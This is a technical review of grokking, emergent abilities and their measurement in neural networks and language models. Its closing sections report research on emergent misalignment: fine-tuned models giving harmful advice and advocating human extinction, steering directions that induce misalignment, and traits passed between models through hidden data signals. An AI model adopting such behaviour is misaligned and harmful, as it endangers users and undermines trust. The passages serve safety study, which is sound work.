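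They first let the networks train normally and recorded the norm at the moment of generalisation. For a given task size and weight decay, it varied by only 1% to 2% when they changed the amount of training data. This looks like the threshold w_c in the delay formula. They then trained new networks with the norm held at a chosen multiple ρ of that value throughout. If the value were a real threshold, networks held above it should never generalise. In fact they did, but later:

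delay ∝ exp(αρ), with α ≈ 7.5

Holding the norm 10% higher therefore roughly doubled the delay. If the norm was held well above its usual value, an experimenter could easily stop training too soon and conclude that the network would never generalise. Rescaling the weights once, without then holding the norm fixed, changed the delay by at most about 15%, because training soon brought the norm back.

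This is good evidence that the norm affects how quickly these networks generalise, although it doesn't have to reach any particular value for them to do so. The effect also depends on the network's design. An attention network showed the same pattern with an exponent about twice as large, but adding layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, weakened the connection between the size of the weights and what the network computes. Most language models use some form of normalisation like this, so a rule based on the total weight norm may not work for them.

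The theories probably conflict less than they appear to. Weight decay, a fixed norm and the corrected training steps all limit the growth of the weights, and all can shorten the delay. But different things must happen in ridge regression, sparse parity and modular addition before the model can generalise, so the delay may have no single cause.

### Forecasts and fits

Most of the numbers in this field come from fitting a formula to runs that have already finished. Truong and colleagues' exponential fits their delays across four task sizes with an R² of 0.996, but they chose its exponent to match those delays and left out a fifth size where the pattern did not hold. Such a fit can show that a law has the right shape, but not that anyone could have predicted the delay in the next run.

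The delay formula has the same limitation, because it needs a value of w_c measured in a finished run. It could then help predict the delay in similar runs. Truong and colleagues found that the norm at generalisation stayed nearly constant across a tenfold range of learning rates. But it rose with the size of the task, and from about 49 to 63 as they reduced weight decay from 3 to 0.3, so the formula has to be recalibrated for each new task size or weight decay.

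The prediction of ungrokking comes closer to a real forecast. Varma and colleagues derived the sharp drop and its independence from weight decay from their theory, then confirmed both. They predicted what would happen and roughly where, but not how many steps it would take.

### The model size at which grokking begins

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tried to predict which networks will grok at all. They trained small transformers on half of the possible divisions modulo a prime. The smallest networks learned neither the training nor the test divisions. Medium-sized ones learned both at about the same time, and larger ones memorised the training divisions before they got the test divisions right.

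A network large enough to memorise its training set does not always grok. Song and Ye estimated that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per weight. The training labels for p = 113 contain about 43,000 bits if they are treated as random, so a network would need roughly 55,000 weights to memorise them. Many networks above this estimated size generalised immediately.

Song and Ye therefore measured how many epochs (passes through the training data) a network needs to reach 99% test accuracy on division, and how many it needs to memorise random labels with the same information content. Larger networks do both faster, but memorising speeds up more. Grokking should begin at the network size where memorising becomes the faster of the two.

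Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the crossing point almost perfectly predicted the order of the sizes at which grokking began, with a correlation of 0.988, but the predicted sizes were typically about 48% too large. The test is also not fully independent, because one of the two speeds comes from the same accuracy curves as the delay.

Song and Ye make a bolder claim about larger primes. They fitted a formula to each speed using only the ten primes, then extended both formulas to larger ones. For primes above about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), the two formulas no longer cross, so no network of any size should grok consistently. They counted a size as grokking consistently only if all ten random seeds showed a delay.

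| Prime | Network sizes that grokked in all ten seeds |
|---|---|
| 173 | 3 |
| 181 | 1 |
| 191 | 1 |
| 193, 197 and 199 | None of those tested |

The pattern at 197 and 199 matches what the formulas predicted and contradicts a simpler extrapolation. Extending the trend in the network size at which grokking began would have put the start for 197 at around 800,000 weights, within the tested range of about 110,000 to 10 million. The formulas also predicted that training on a smaller share of the divisions would bring grokking back at 197, and it did.

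Song and Ye call their comparison with the fitted formulas retrospective, so it was not quite a forecast. The run at 199 comes closest to one, because they fixed the 19 network sizes and ten seeds before collecting the results and did not change the formulas. But they already had the results for 197 when they chose those sizes.

The fitted formulas may also have given the right answer partly by luck. They implied that the curves for the two speeds wouldn't cross, but the curves did cross when Song and Ye measured the speeds directly at six primes from 173 to 197. At 197 the crossing was at about 12 million weights, though its position was very uncertain.

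"Consistent grokking" is also a weak standard, because a delay of a single epoch counts. At 197, 31 of 177 runs in the main set had delays, of between one and six epochs. An epoch was only about 38 steps, so these delays are far shorter than the thousands of steps that made grokking famous. Testing more seeds also makes it more likely that one will show no delay and disqualify the size. Using ten seeds instead of five would have changed the verdict for one network at 199.

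### Early-warning signals

A researcher who can't predict the delay might still detect the change before test accuracy rises. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) proposes a measure based on a network's internal activity just before its output layer, using examples held out from training. The measure is the average squared distance between the centres of different classes, divided by the average squared spread within each class. It rises as examples with the same answer gather together and move away from the rest.

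Golwala raised a flag when the ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold from preliminary tests on one seed and kept it fixed for all the experiments. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the flag always came before test accuracy reached 95%.

| Signal | Average lead (steps) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of distances | 950 | 250 |
| Fall in the weight norm | −450 (late) | 200 |
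| Slowly changing part of the gradient | −1,862 (late) | 3,532 |

The first signal is clearly the best of the three on this task, but it doesn't show when generalisation will come. In single runs on other tasks, its lead was 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division and 14,800 for combining rearrangements of five objects. On that last task, the weight norm also gave 12,600 steps' warning, so it isn't always a late signal.

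All eight runs eventually generalised, so they can't be used to estimate how often the measure would wrongly predict generalisation in networks that never generalise. The measure also requires held-out examples with known answers. These can be used to check test accuracy directly, so the measure's only benefit is advance notice.

Other signals have appeared in 2026. One, by Sivasankar, tracks the waves a network uses for modular addition and gives about 1,700 steps of warning on average, according to *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026). Like the progress measures for the same task, it requires knowing what kind of solution to look for.

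### A measurement taken too soon

Truong's own study, from July 2026, audits measurements that researchers take at the moment of generalisation. It gives a reason for caution about what early-warning signals mean, though it doesn't test whether they work. Its main example is effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a network uses to encode its inputs. A low rank suggests a simple solution.

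In simple networks learning modular arithmetic, the rank at generalisation was three to five times its eventual value, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 times in transformers. In the simple networks, the rank kept falling for tens of thousands of steps after test accuracy had risen. In one comparison, two networks had ranks of about 46 and 48 when they generalised, but with further training one settled at around 42 and the other fell to 12. A researcher who measured them only at generalisation would have concluded that their solutions were similarly complex.

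The timing of the fall in rank also depended on the network's design. In one attention network, 87% of the fall was complete by the time the network generalised. Adding layer normalisation, with no other change, reduced that to 25%. So a signal based on rank could come before generalisation in one network and mostly after it in another.

Truong also reports a test with criteria fixed in advance, which is rare in this field. In the simple networks, a larger weight norm always went with a lower final rank (a rank correlation of −1.0). The test was whether the same relationship would hold in a transformer, but the correlation there was +0.14.

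## Repeated measurement: how scoring rules and random seeds make learning look abrupt

Most of the sudden changes described so far were jumps in accuracy, seen in one network or a handful. Researchers can check how sudden such a jump is by scoring the same answers differently, or by retraining the network with different random seeds. These checks matter most for emergent abilities, which seem to appear as models get larger.

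### All ten symbols right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many emergent abilities come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each symbol right independently with probability p, it gets credit with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Expected wrong symbols out of ten | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
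|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

From the first row to the second, errors per answer fall by three, but the score rises by only 11 percentage points. From the second row to the third, errors fall by half as much, yet the score rises by 49 points. A series of models whose accuracy per symbol improved steadily would therefore seem to have no ability and then suddenly acquire it.

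Small tests make this worse. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws, the finding that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. Suppose the loss per symbol for a model with N weights is

ℓ = (c/N)ᵃ

where c and a are positive constants. The model then gets a symbol right with probability exp(−ℓ) and an answer of L symbols right with probability exp(−Lℓ). Both change smoothly with N, but the second stays close to zero until ℓ has fallen to around 1/L. Errors in a real answer aren't independent, so the formula is only approximate.

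"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether scoring rules can make learning look abrupt. It gave GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When the whole answer had to be right, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. But performance improved smoothly with model size when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance.

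Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for it appeared under just two scores, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. The paper doesn't give the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two scores, which limits what this count shows. In a better test, the researchers took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed emergence and rescored them with a smooth measure, and the jumps disappeared.

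The paper adds a warning about luck. With about 220 tasks, 40 scores and ten model families, a few jumps could turn up by chance. (The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, but its own figures multiply to 88,000.)

### Emergent abilities on demand

If a scoring rule can create a jump in performance, researchers should be able to produce one where nobody has seen any. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with small image networks.

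"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment with LeNet digit classifiers of different sizes, trained on MNIST. Accuracy on single digits rose smoothly with size. But when the same networks were scored on sets of up to ten digits, with credit only if every digit was right, the ability to classify digits seemed to emerge at a certain size. If errors are independent, a network that is right on 70% of single digits gets all ten right about 3% of the time, while one that is right on 98% does so about 82% of the time.

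Transformers that label handwritten characters gave a similar result. The third experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted an image as a success only if its error was below a cutoff, some cutoffs made the ability to reconstruct images seem to appear suddenly.

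This clearly shows that a score can create a jump, because the networks were the same under both scores. It doesn't show that every jump arises this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. Nor does it make all-or-nothing scores wrong. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for nine correct digits out of ten, so for that person the model does become useful suddenly. The usual claim is that the change is both sudden and unpredictable, and the argument is stronger against the second part.

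### Jumps that survive a smooth score

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think this work fully dispelled the notion of emergence. One objection is that a smooth score can improve without any progress on the task. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* gives the example of 10 + 11 = 21. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so counting wrong digits scores them equally, although 22 is much closer.

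Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, make a similar objection to the Brier score, the smooth measure in the LaMDA test. Their version adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On four-option questions where each letter is right equally often, a model that always answers "A" with certainty averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so a drop from 1.5 to 0.75 isn't progress. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted. That would make the abilities look emergent again, but the calculation relies on a guess about how the plotted scores were scaled.

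Du and colleagues also trained their own language models and tested copies saved throughout training on 12 benchmarks. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the training loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems), all three models stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved. Models of different sizes performed about equally well when they had the same loss.

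On the exam questions, the threshold also appeared with smooth scores, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create it. The probability of the right answer stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, and the Brier score was no better than uniform guessing before then. Du and colleagues didn't report smooth scores for the word problems. The figure of 2.2 depends on the training text and how the model divides it into tokens, so it doesn't apply to other developers' models.

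If these abilities appear when a model's loss falls below a threshold, a small model trained on enough text can gain them too. For example, a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights, trained on more text but with less computation, outperformed the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on one of the exam benchmarks.

Another reply is that something inside the network changes abruptly, as when an induction head formed in Reddy's small transformer. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* reports such a change in a transformer trained on an artificial language with 900 things and 18,000 properties. The language's rules determine which words go together, so a telephone can ring but can't walk. The network learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly to almost always doing so, and the loss dropped at the same point.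 Soon afterwards, it improved suddenly at unscrambling sentences and building them from given words. Since loss is a smooth score, and several tasks improved together, the scoring rule is unlikely to be the cause.

### A lottery across seeds

Graphs of emergent abilities usually show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, giving every transformer a different random seed. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

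At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks mostly right on the longer sums and others mostly wrong. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. A researcher who trained one network per size would often see such a jump and could easily mistake it for the size at which the task becomes learnable.

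Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at five increasing sizes, and that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%. The average score then rises in equal steps from 9% to 81%. But someone who trains one network per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%, which could come at any of the last four sizes. Neither the steady rise nor the single jump describes a typical network. At the middle size, for example, the average is 45%, but every run scores either 0% or 90%.

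Using 250 seeds per size, Zhao and colleagues found real examples of both patterns in a second task, counting from one number to another. One seed gave an abrupt curve across sizes and another an almost straight line. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws. Over one range of widths, average accuracy on this task fell as the networks got wider because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

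The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a smooth score based on the worst loss on any symbol in the answer, so better scoring doesn't remove this kind of abruptness. There was also a real threshold in network size. For addition, successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs still failed until the networks were larger. In the counting task, no single-layer network, however wide, could handle longer sequences.

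The same split appeared in a test of English grammar. Turning "The dog that can bark will sit" into a question requires moving "will", the main auxiliary verb, rather than "can", the first one. The questions in the training data were consistent with moving either the main auxiliary or the first, although other sentences favoured the correct rule. Of 80 six-layer transformers trained on the same mixture, most followed the correct rule on nearly every new sentence, but some moved the first auxiliary nearly every time. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, as if they had learned neither rule consistently.

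For larger models, Zhao and colleagues used a substitute for repeated training that needs less compute. They took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, replaced its last layers with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached that level in every run when exam questions made up only 10% of the data.

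In this case, the random seed mostly affected whether a run learned to answer in the right format. Runs that scored near zero had failed to give a valid letter, and many "successful" runs did no better than guessing. The copies also shared all their earlier layers, so full training runs might differ more or less than these did. The overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 seeds, so a developer who watched only that loss could not have told which runs had learned the format.

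### Fifty language models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a better substitute, the Pythia family of open models, which has copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each.

One test gave the model a list of digits followed by the same list without its last digit. The model passed if the missing digit was its most likely next token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this in 143,000 training steps, while all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely among models of the same size. The pattern was similar for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people receives something in a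 sentence, although most models were too small to do the last one reliably.

The change was abrupt even on a smooth score. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies, usually 1,000 steps apart. However, each test used a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, so an average over many prompts would probably rise more gradually.

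To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the attention patterns of the first copy that could solve a prompt with those of the copy just before it. These patterns determine how much each attention head takes from each earlier position. Two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly in the earlier copy had clear roles in the repetition task in the later one, with one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to copy.

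They then replaced the earlier copy's attention patterns with the later copy's, first in one head at a time, then together in the 16 heads where this had most raised the probability of the right answer. The earlier copy could now solve the task, and most of the gap between the two copies disappeared.

This is good evidence that the earlier copy lacked the ability because of its attention patterns, since the rest of its weights were unchanged. But the change brought the ability forward by only one saved copy, and the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. Still, the choice wasn't arbitrary. In the largest models, the important heads for different repetition prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance, though the overlap was only 7% in one model.

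An experiment with an artificial task suggests why such patterns appear suddenly. A one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each depending on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits was odd or even. As in the sparse parity task, knowing only one or two of the three bits doesn't help predict the output. The loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops. In the drop the researchers examined, two attention heads had together begun to attend to the right three bits for one output. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right bits from the start, the flat periods disappeared.

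Longer inputs made the search much harder. In another artificial task, a network learned a rule in shorter rows but made no progress in 10,000 steps when it had to find a few relevant cells in a row of 512. More attention heads generally helped, perhaps because each head searches separately. That might explain why larger language models gain abilities earlier, but Baherwani and colleagues tested only basic abilities in models with fewer than half a billion weights.

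### Where the threshold falls

Even a real threshold isn't a fixed property of the task. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) trained tiny transformers to find the maximum, minimum, median or sum of nested lists of numbers, with sums wrapping around after 25. For each of the 15 possible mixtures of these operations, it estimated the network size at which accuracy passed 50%.

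Sums were the hardest operation, and training on them alone required at least twice as many weights as training on any mixture that included them. Of these mixtures, the one with all four operations needed the smallest networks.

The networks' internal encodings of the numbers suggest an explanation. Networks trained on mixtures encoded the numbers in order, and those whose mixture included sums also separated odd from even. Networks trained only on sums showed no clear order, as if they had memorised the addition table symbol by symbol. To check this, the researchers shuffled the table so that it could only be memorised. In a version with ten numbers, the shuffled table was almost as hard to learn as ordinary sums alone.

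They also trained a network on maximums and medians, then gradually replaced these with sums. A network about seven times smaller than the usual threshold learned to add this way. So when a network can't learn a task, the reason may be its earlier training rather than its size.

A similar approach may help with language. Baherwani and colleagues found that models trained first on artificial data tended to complete repeated words sooner. This training didn't consistently help with numbered lists, and they used only four seeds.

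*A Percolation Model of Emergence* tries to calculate where a threshold falls, using the artificial language with things and properties. It treats each thing and each property as a point, and draws a line between two points whenever a sentence puts them together. With few lines, the points form only small, separate clusters. Past a critical number of lines, most of the points suddenly join into one large cluster, which physicists call percolation. The idea is that a model can then infer that a lawyer can walk, even if no sentence put the two together, because lawyers and walking are connected through other people and properties.

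For E things and K properties, the critical number of lines is about

√(EK)

so four times as many properties should double the wait. The model's ability to match things with descriptive properties began to improve at points that fit this prediction. But its ability to unscramble sentences about those properties followed K to the power 1.5, which means an eightfold wait for four times as many properties. The paper has no explanation for that exponent, which also changed when the researchers doubled the number of things.

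### Forecasting abilities across scale

These studies suggest several ways to forecast an ability before training a larger model.

One method is to extrapolate a smooth score and convert it into the score that matters. If extrapolating from small models gives 95% of symbols right for a larger one, the larger model should get about 60% of ten-symbol answers right. The conversion magnifies small errors in the predicted symbol accuracy. At 93% of symbols right, the model would get 48% of answers right, and at 97% it would get 74%.

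Du and colleagues' results suggest a second method. If an ability appears when the training loss falls below η, and the loss of a model with N weights is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α for a fixed amount of training data, the ability should appear at

N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Here L∞ is the lowest loss any size could reach, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to smaller models. With α = 0.3, a 10% error in the gap η − L∞ shifts the predicted size by roughly a third. More seriously, the method requires η, and the only way to measure η so far is to train a model that already has the ability. The method can then predict when other models trained on the same data will acquire that ability, but not when a new ability will first appear.

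A third method is to train small models specifically on the task. According to Zhao and colleagues, Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that this can make an emergent ability appear in smaller models. Such training could give early notice of abilities that small models can learn but that rarely come up in their training text.

The percolation formula is the most ambitious approach, because it starts from the structure of the data. But the delay was already known when the model was built, so the formula only explained it after the fact. It also required knowing exactly which structure the network had to learn, which nobody knows for most abilities of language models.

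Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasters should predict two numbers for each model size, the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. Both changed fairly gradually in their addition task, except where success first became possible. Estimating them takes many runs per size, which is practical for small transformers but not for the largest models. All of these methods also need a test for the ability, so forecasters can't use them to predict one that nobody has thought to look for.

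### What one training run can tell a developer

Jumps under pass-or-fail scores are the easiest to remove, because rescoring the same answers or asking more questions is often enough to reveal steady progress. If a graph shows a jump but has only one run per model size, running many seeds at each size may show that the odds of success rise gradually. These methods don't remove the sudden change within a single run when a model learns the attention pattern for a particular prompt, or the minimum size below which no run succeeds.

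A developer with one finished model therefore learns more from a success than from a failure. A success shows that the size and training data can be enough, but a failure is only weak evidence that they can't be, because a nearly identical run might have succeeded. Rejecting a 30% success rate at the usual 5% level takes nine failures in a row. All ten of the 160-million-weight Pythia models succeeded, but even that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69% (95% confidence interval).

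Researchers can learn more from one run, with little extra compute, by testing copies of the model saved throughout training. They can check whether the probability of the right answer was already rising or had just jumped, and whether many prompts became solvable together or one by one, but they can't tell from these copies what would have happened with another seed.

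## Observations of large and deployed models: which surprises recur

Researchers studying a large language model usually have only the finished model and sometimes copies saved during training. They can check whether a surprise seen in small networks also occurs in the large model, but it's harder to tell whether it has the same cause. Subliminal learning, for example, occurs in both digit classifiers and language models, apparently for different reasons. The order of discovery also matters, because researchers can't use a small network to predict a behaviour they have already seen in a large one.

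### Grokking in a model that reads its data once

In the modular addition experiment by Nanda and colleagues, the network processed every training sum about 10,000 times before it generalised. Most language models train on each piece of text only about once. If a model predicts a text well before training on it, it can't have memorised that text unless it trained on a copy earlier, so it must be using patterns from other texts. The loss on each new batch is therefore much like a test loss, and the long period of good training performance but poor test performance that defines grokking in small networks can hardly appear.

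In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a gap between how well a language model predicts its training text and how well it does on separate tests. They examined ten copies of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights, saved at equal intervals during training. They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it had fallen below a small threshold and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each copy to follow instructions, then tested it on maths, programming, common sense and chemistry.

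The model memorised different texts at different times, and there was no point at which most of its test answers improved together. Li, Fan and Zhou conclude that grokking across the whole model doesn't occur in this kind of training. Test scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised enough texts, and maths and programming needed many more memorised texts than the other subjects.

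They then grouped training texts by when the model memorised them, grouped test questions by when it began to answer them correctly and kept doing so, and paired groups with similar content. In the four maths pairs they show, accuracy on the questions rose sharply some time after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. They call this local grokking.

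The leaps are weak evidence because the sorting guarantees them. If a group contains only questions that the model answered correctly from the sixth copy onwards, the fifth copy must have got them all wrong. Accuracy in that group would jump from 0% to 100% even if the model had learned the questions one by one at a steady pace. The delay is more interesting, because the sorting doesn't guarantee that the questions come later than the texts. But ten copies give only a rough idea of how long the delay is, and its length depends on how the researchers matched texts to questions.

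OLMoE's internal routing gives better evidence of hidden progress. Each layer of the model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the model began to process similar texts with more similar sequences of experts. The average difference between these sequences correlated with test accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, depending on the subject, and was a much better predictor of it than training loss.

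Li, Fan and Zhou propose this measure as a way to monitor generalisation with almost no extra computation, but it needs testing on other training runs first. They calculated the correlations using only copies of the model saved after accuracy had begun to rise, apparently as few as four in some subjects. (A rank correlation of 0.9487 recurs in their results, and four copies give this value when two of them tie.) Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points.

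### Addition in base ten

The evidence is better for the trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for this method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three language models with between 6 and 8 billion weights. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

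Inside the models, a number a is represented approximately by a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

That is one straight line and four circles, or nine values. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix.

The language models' circles have different periods from those in the small network, where the circle with frequency 14, for example, repeated about every eight steps. The language models' periods suit decimal numbers. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

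The line is needed because ordinary sums don't wrap around. Suppose a model worked out 47 + 38 = 85 by scoring each possible answer with equally weighted cosines, as in the earlier small-network example.

| Period | Score for 85 | Score for 86 | Score for 95 | Score for 185 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.81 | 1 |
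| Total | 4 | 1.12 | 3.81 | 4 |

The short periods easily rule out 86, but 95 comes close to the right answer, and only the line can distinguish 85 from 185.

To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal activity for that number with the activity from the correct sum. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit for the correct answer by 8.34. Using only the fitted helix, which consists of nine values, raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A fitted curve with equally many terms but no circles raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing all the activity for that number.

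In GPT-J, attention heads in the middle layers bring the two numbers together. The hidden units in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into logits. Nobody yet knows how those units combine the two helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the units use the trigonometric identities, but couldn't isolate that step, and note that Nanda and colleagues hadn't isolated it in the small network either. GPT-J therefore resembles the small network more clearly in how it represents numbers than in how it calculates. As the pizza method showed, two networks can both place numbers on circles and still combine them differently.

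The helix also doesn't explain everything these models do with numbers. For multiplication by 1.5, it did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of values. The evidence for the clock method was weaker in Llama than in the other two models. Some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, process numbers one digit at a time and must need extra steps. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb, each carried out by particular units, rather than with a single method. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be only one of several methods, and that models of other sizes may use different ones.

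In this case the small network clearly helped. People already knew that language models could add, but Kantamneni and Tegmark learned from the 2023 study what to look for inside them.

### Does in-context learning fade in larger models?

Singh and colleagues found that small transformers can gain in-context learning and then lose it while their training loss keeps falling. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports something similar in Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion weights. The study used simple logical arguments to test copies of the model saved at intervals during training, up to step 141,000. Accuracy with common words kept improving until it was nearly perfect, but accuracy with tokens that had never appeared in training rose early and then fell to chance or below.

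This looks like a general method giving way to one that depends on familiar words, but the test is very narrow, because users hardly ever give a language model a token it has never seen. The model may only have adapted to the internal encodings of familiar tokens, so that an untrained encoding became increasingly unlike the ones it had learned to use. It could lose this skill while getting better at learning from examples written in ordinary words.

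GPT-2 large did even worse than Pythia on unseen tokens. Further training with a technique called probabilistic temporary forgetting restored the ability, so the model's design doesn't prevent it.

Fully trained language models can generally still learn in context, from examples in their input. One possible reason is that word frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. Training data with that kind of distribution allowed Chan and colleagues' small network to keep both in-context learning and the ability to recall information stored in its weights. If so, the complete loss of in-context learning in other small networks would be a poor guide to what happens in models trained on text.

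### Emergent misalignment

Some surprises appeared in large models first. The best known is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned finished language models, training them further on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

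The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The lower figure better indicates how broadly the model had changed.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly the same code, presented as material for a security course. The effect largely disappeared, so the code's apparent purpose seems to matter as well as its insecurity. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

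Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and even examples that look harmless individually. Domingues et al. describe it as robust across model families and sizes. Turner et al. and Soligo et al. produced it with a LoRA correction of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. For a 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix, that correction has only 10,240 adjustable numbers.

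The effect isn't equally clear in every smaller model. Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The networks trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The original difference was absent or reversed.

"Smaller" here still means billions of weights. A digit classifier can give only ten answers, so it has no broader behaviour that could go wrong. Researchers could look for a weaker version of the effect, such as a classifier that changes its answers on unrelated images after narrow retraining, but it would lack the broader misbehaviour that makes the effect worrying.

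### Why a narrow lesson spreads

There are several competing explanations for why fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave more broadly. One is that the model has already learned something like a harmful character from text, and fine-tuning strengthens it. A related explanation is that the model uses the examples as evidence about who wrote them. An assistant that quietly writes insecure code is probably not well-meaning, so the model becomes more like an ill-meaning author in general. A third explanation is that changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead argues that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training.

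Nadaf tested the first idea on the 14-billion-weight model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious, so any difference in its internal activity had to come from the description. The differences were far more similar in direction across four unrelated subjects than expected by chance.

Nadaf then blocked those directions while fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

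This is good evidence that the directions can produce broad misalignment in this model. It is less clear that they explain how a narrow lesson generalises, because blocking them also stopped the model from learning it. The model had already been through chat training, so the experiment can't show where the directions came from. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found signs that the outcome depends on the model's state before fine-tuning. They could use a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

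The mechanism resembles the one Blank and colleagues proposed for subliminal learning, in which a single direction carries a liking for cats. The two effects can also occur together. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model trained on insecure code can pass its misalignment to another model through filtered number sequences.

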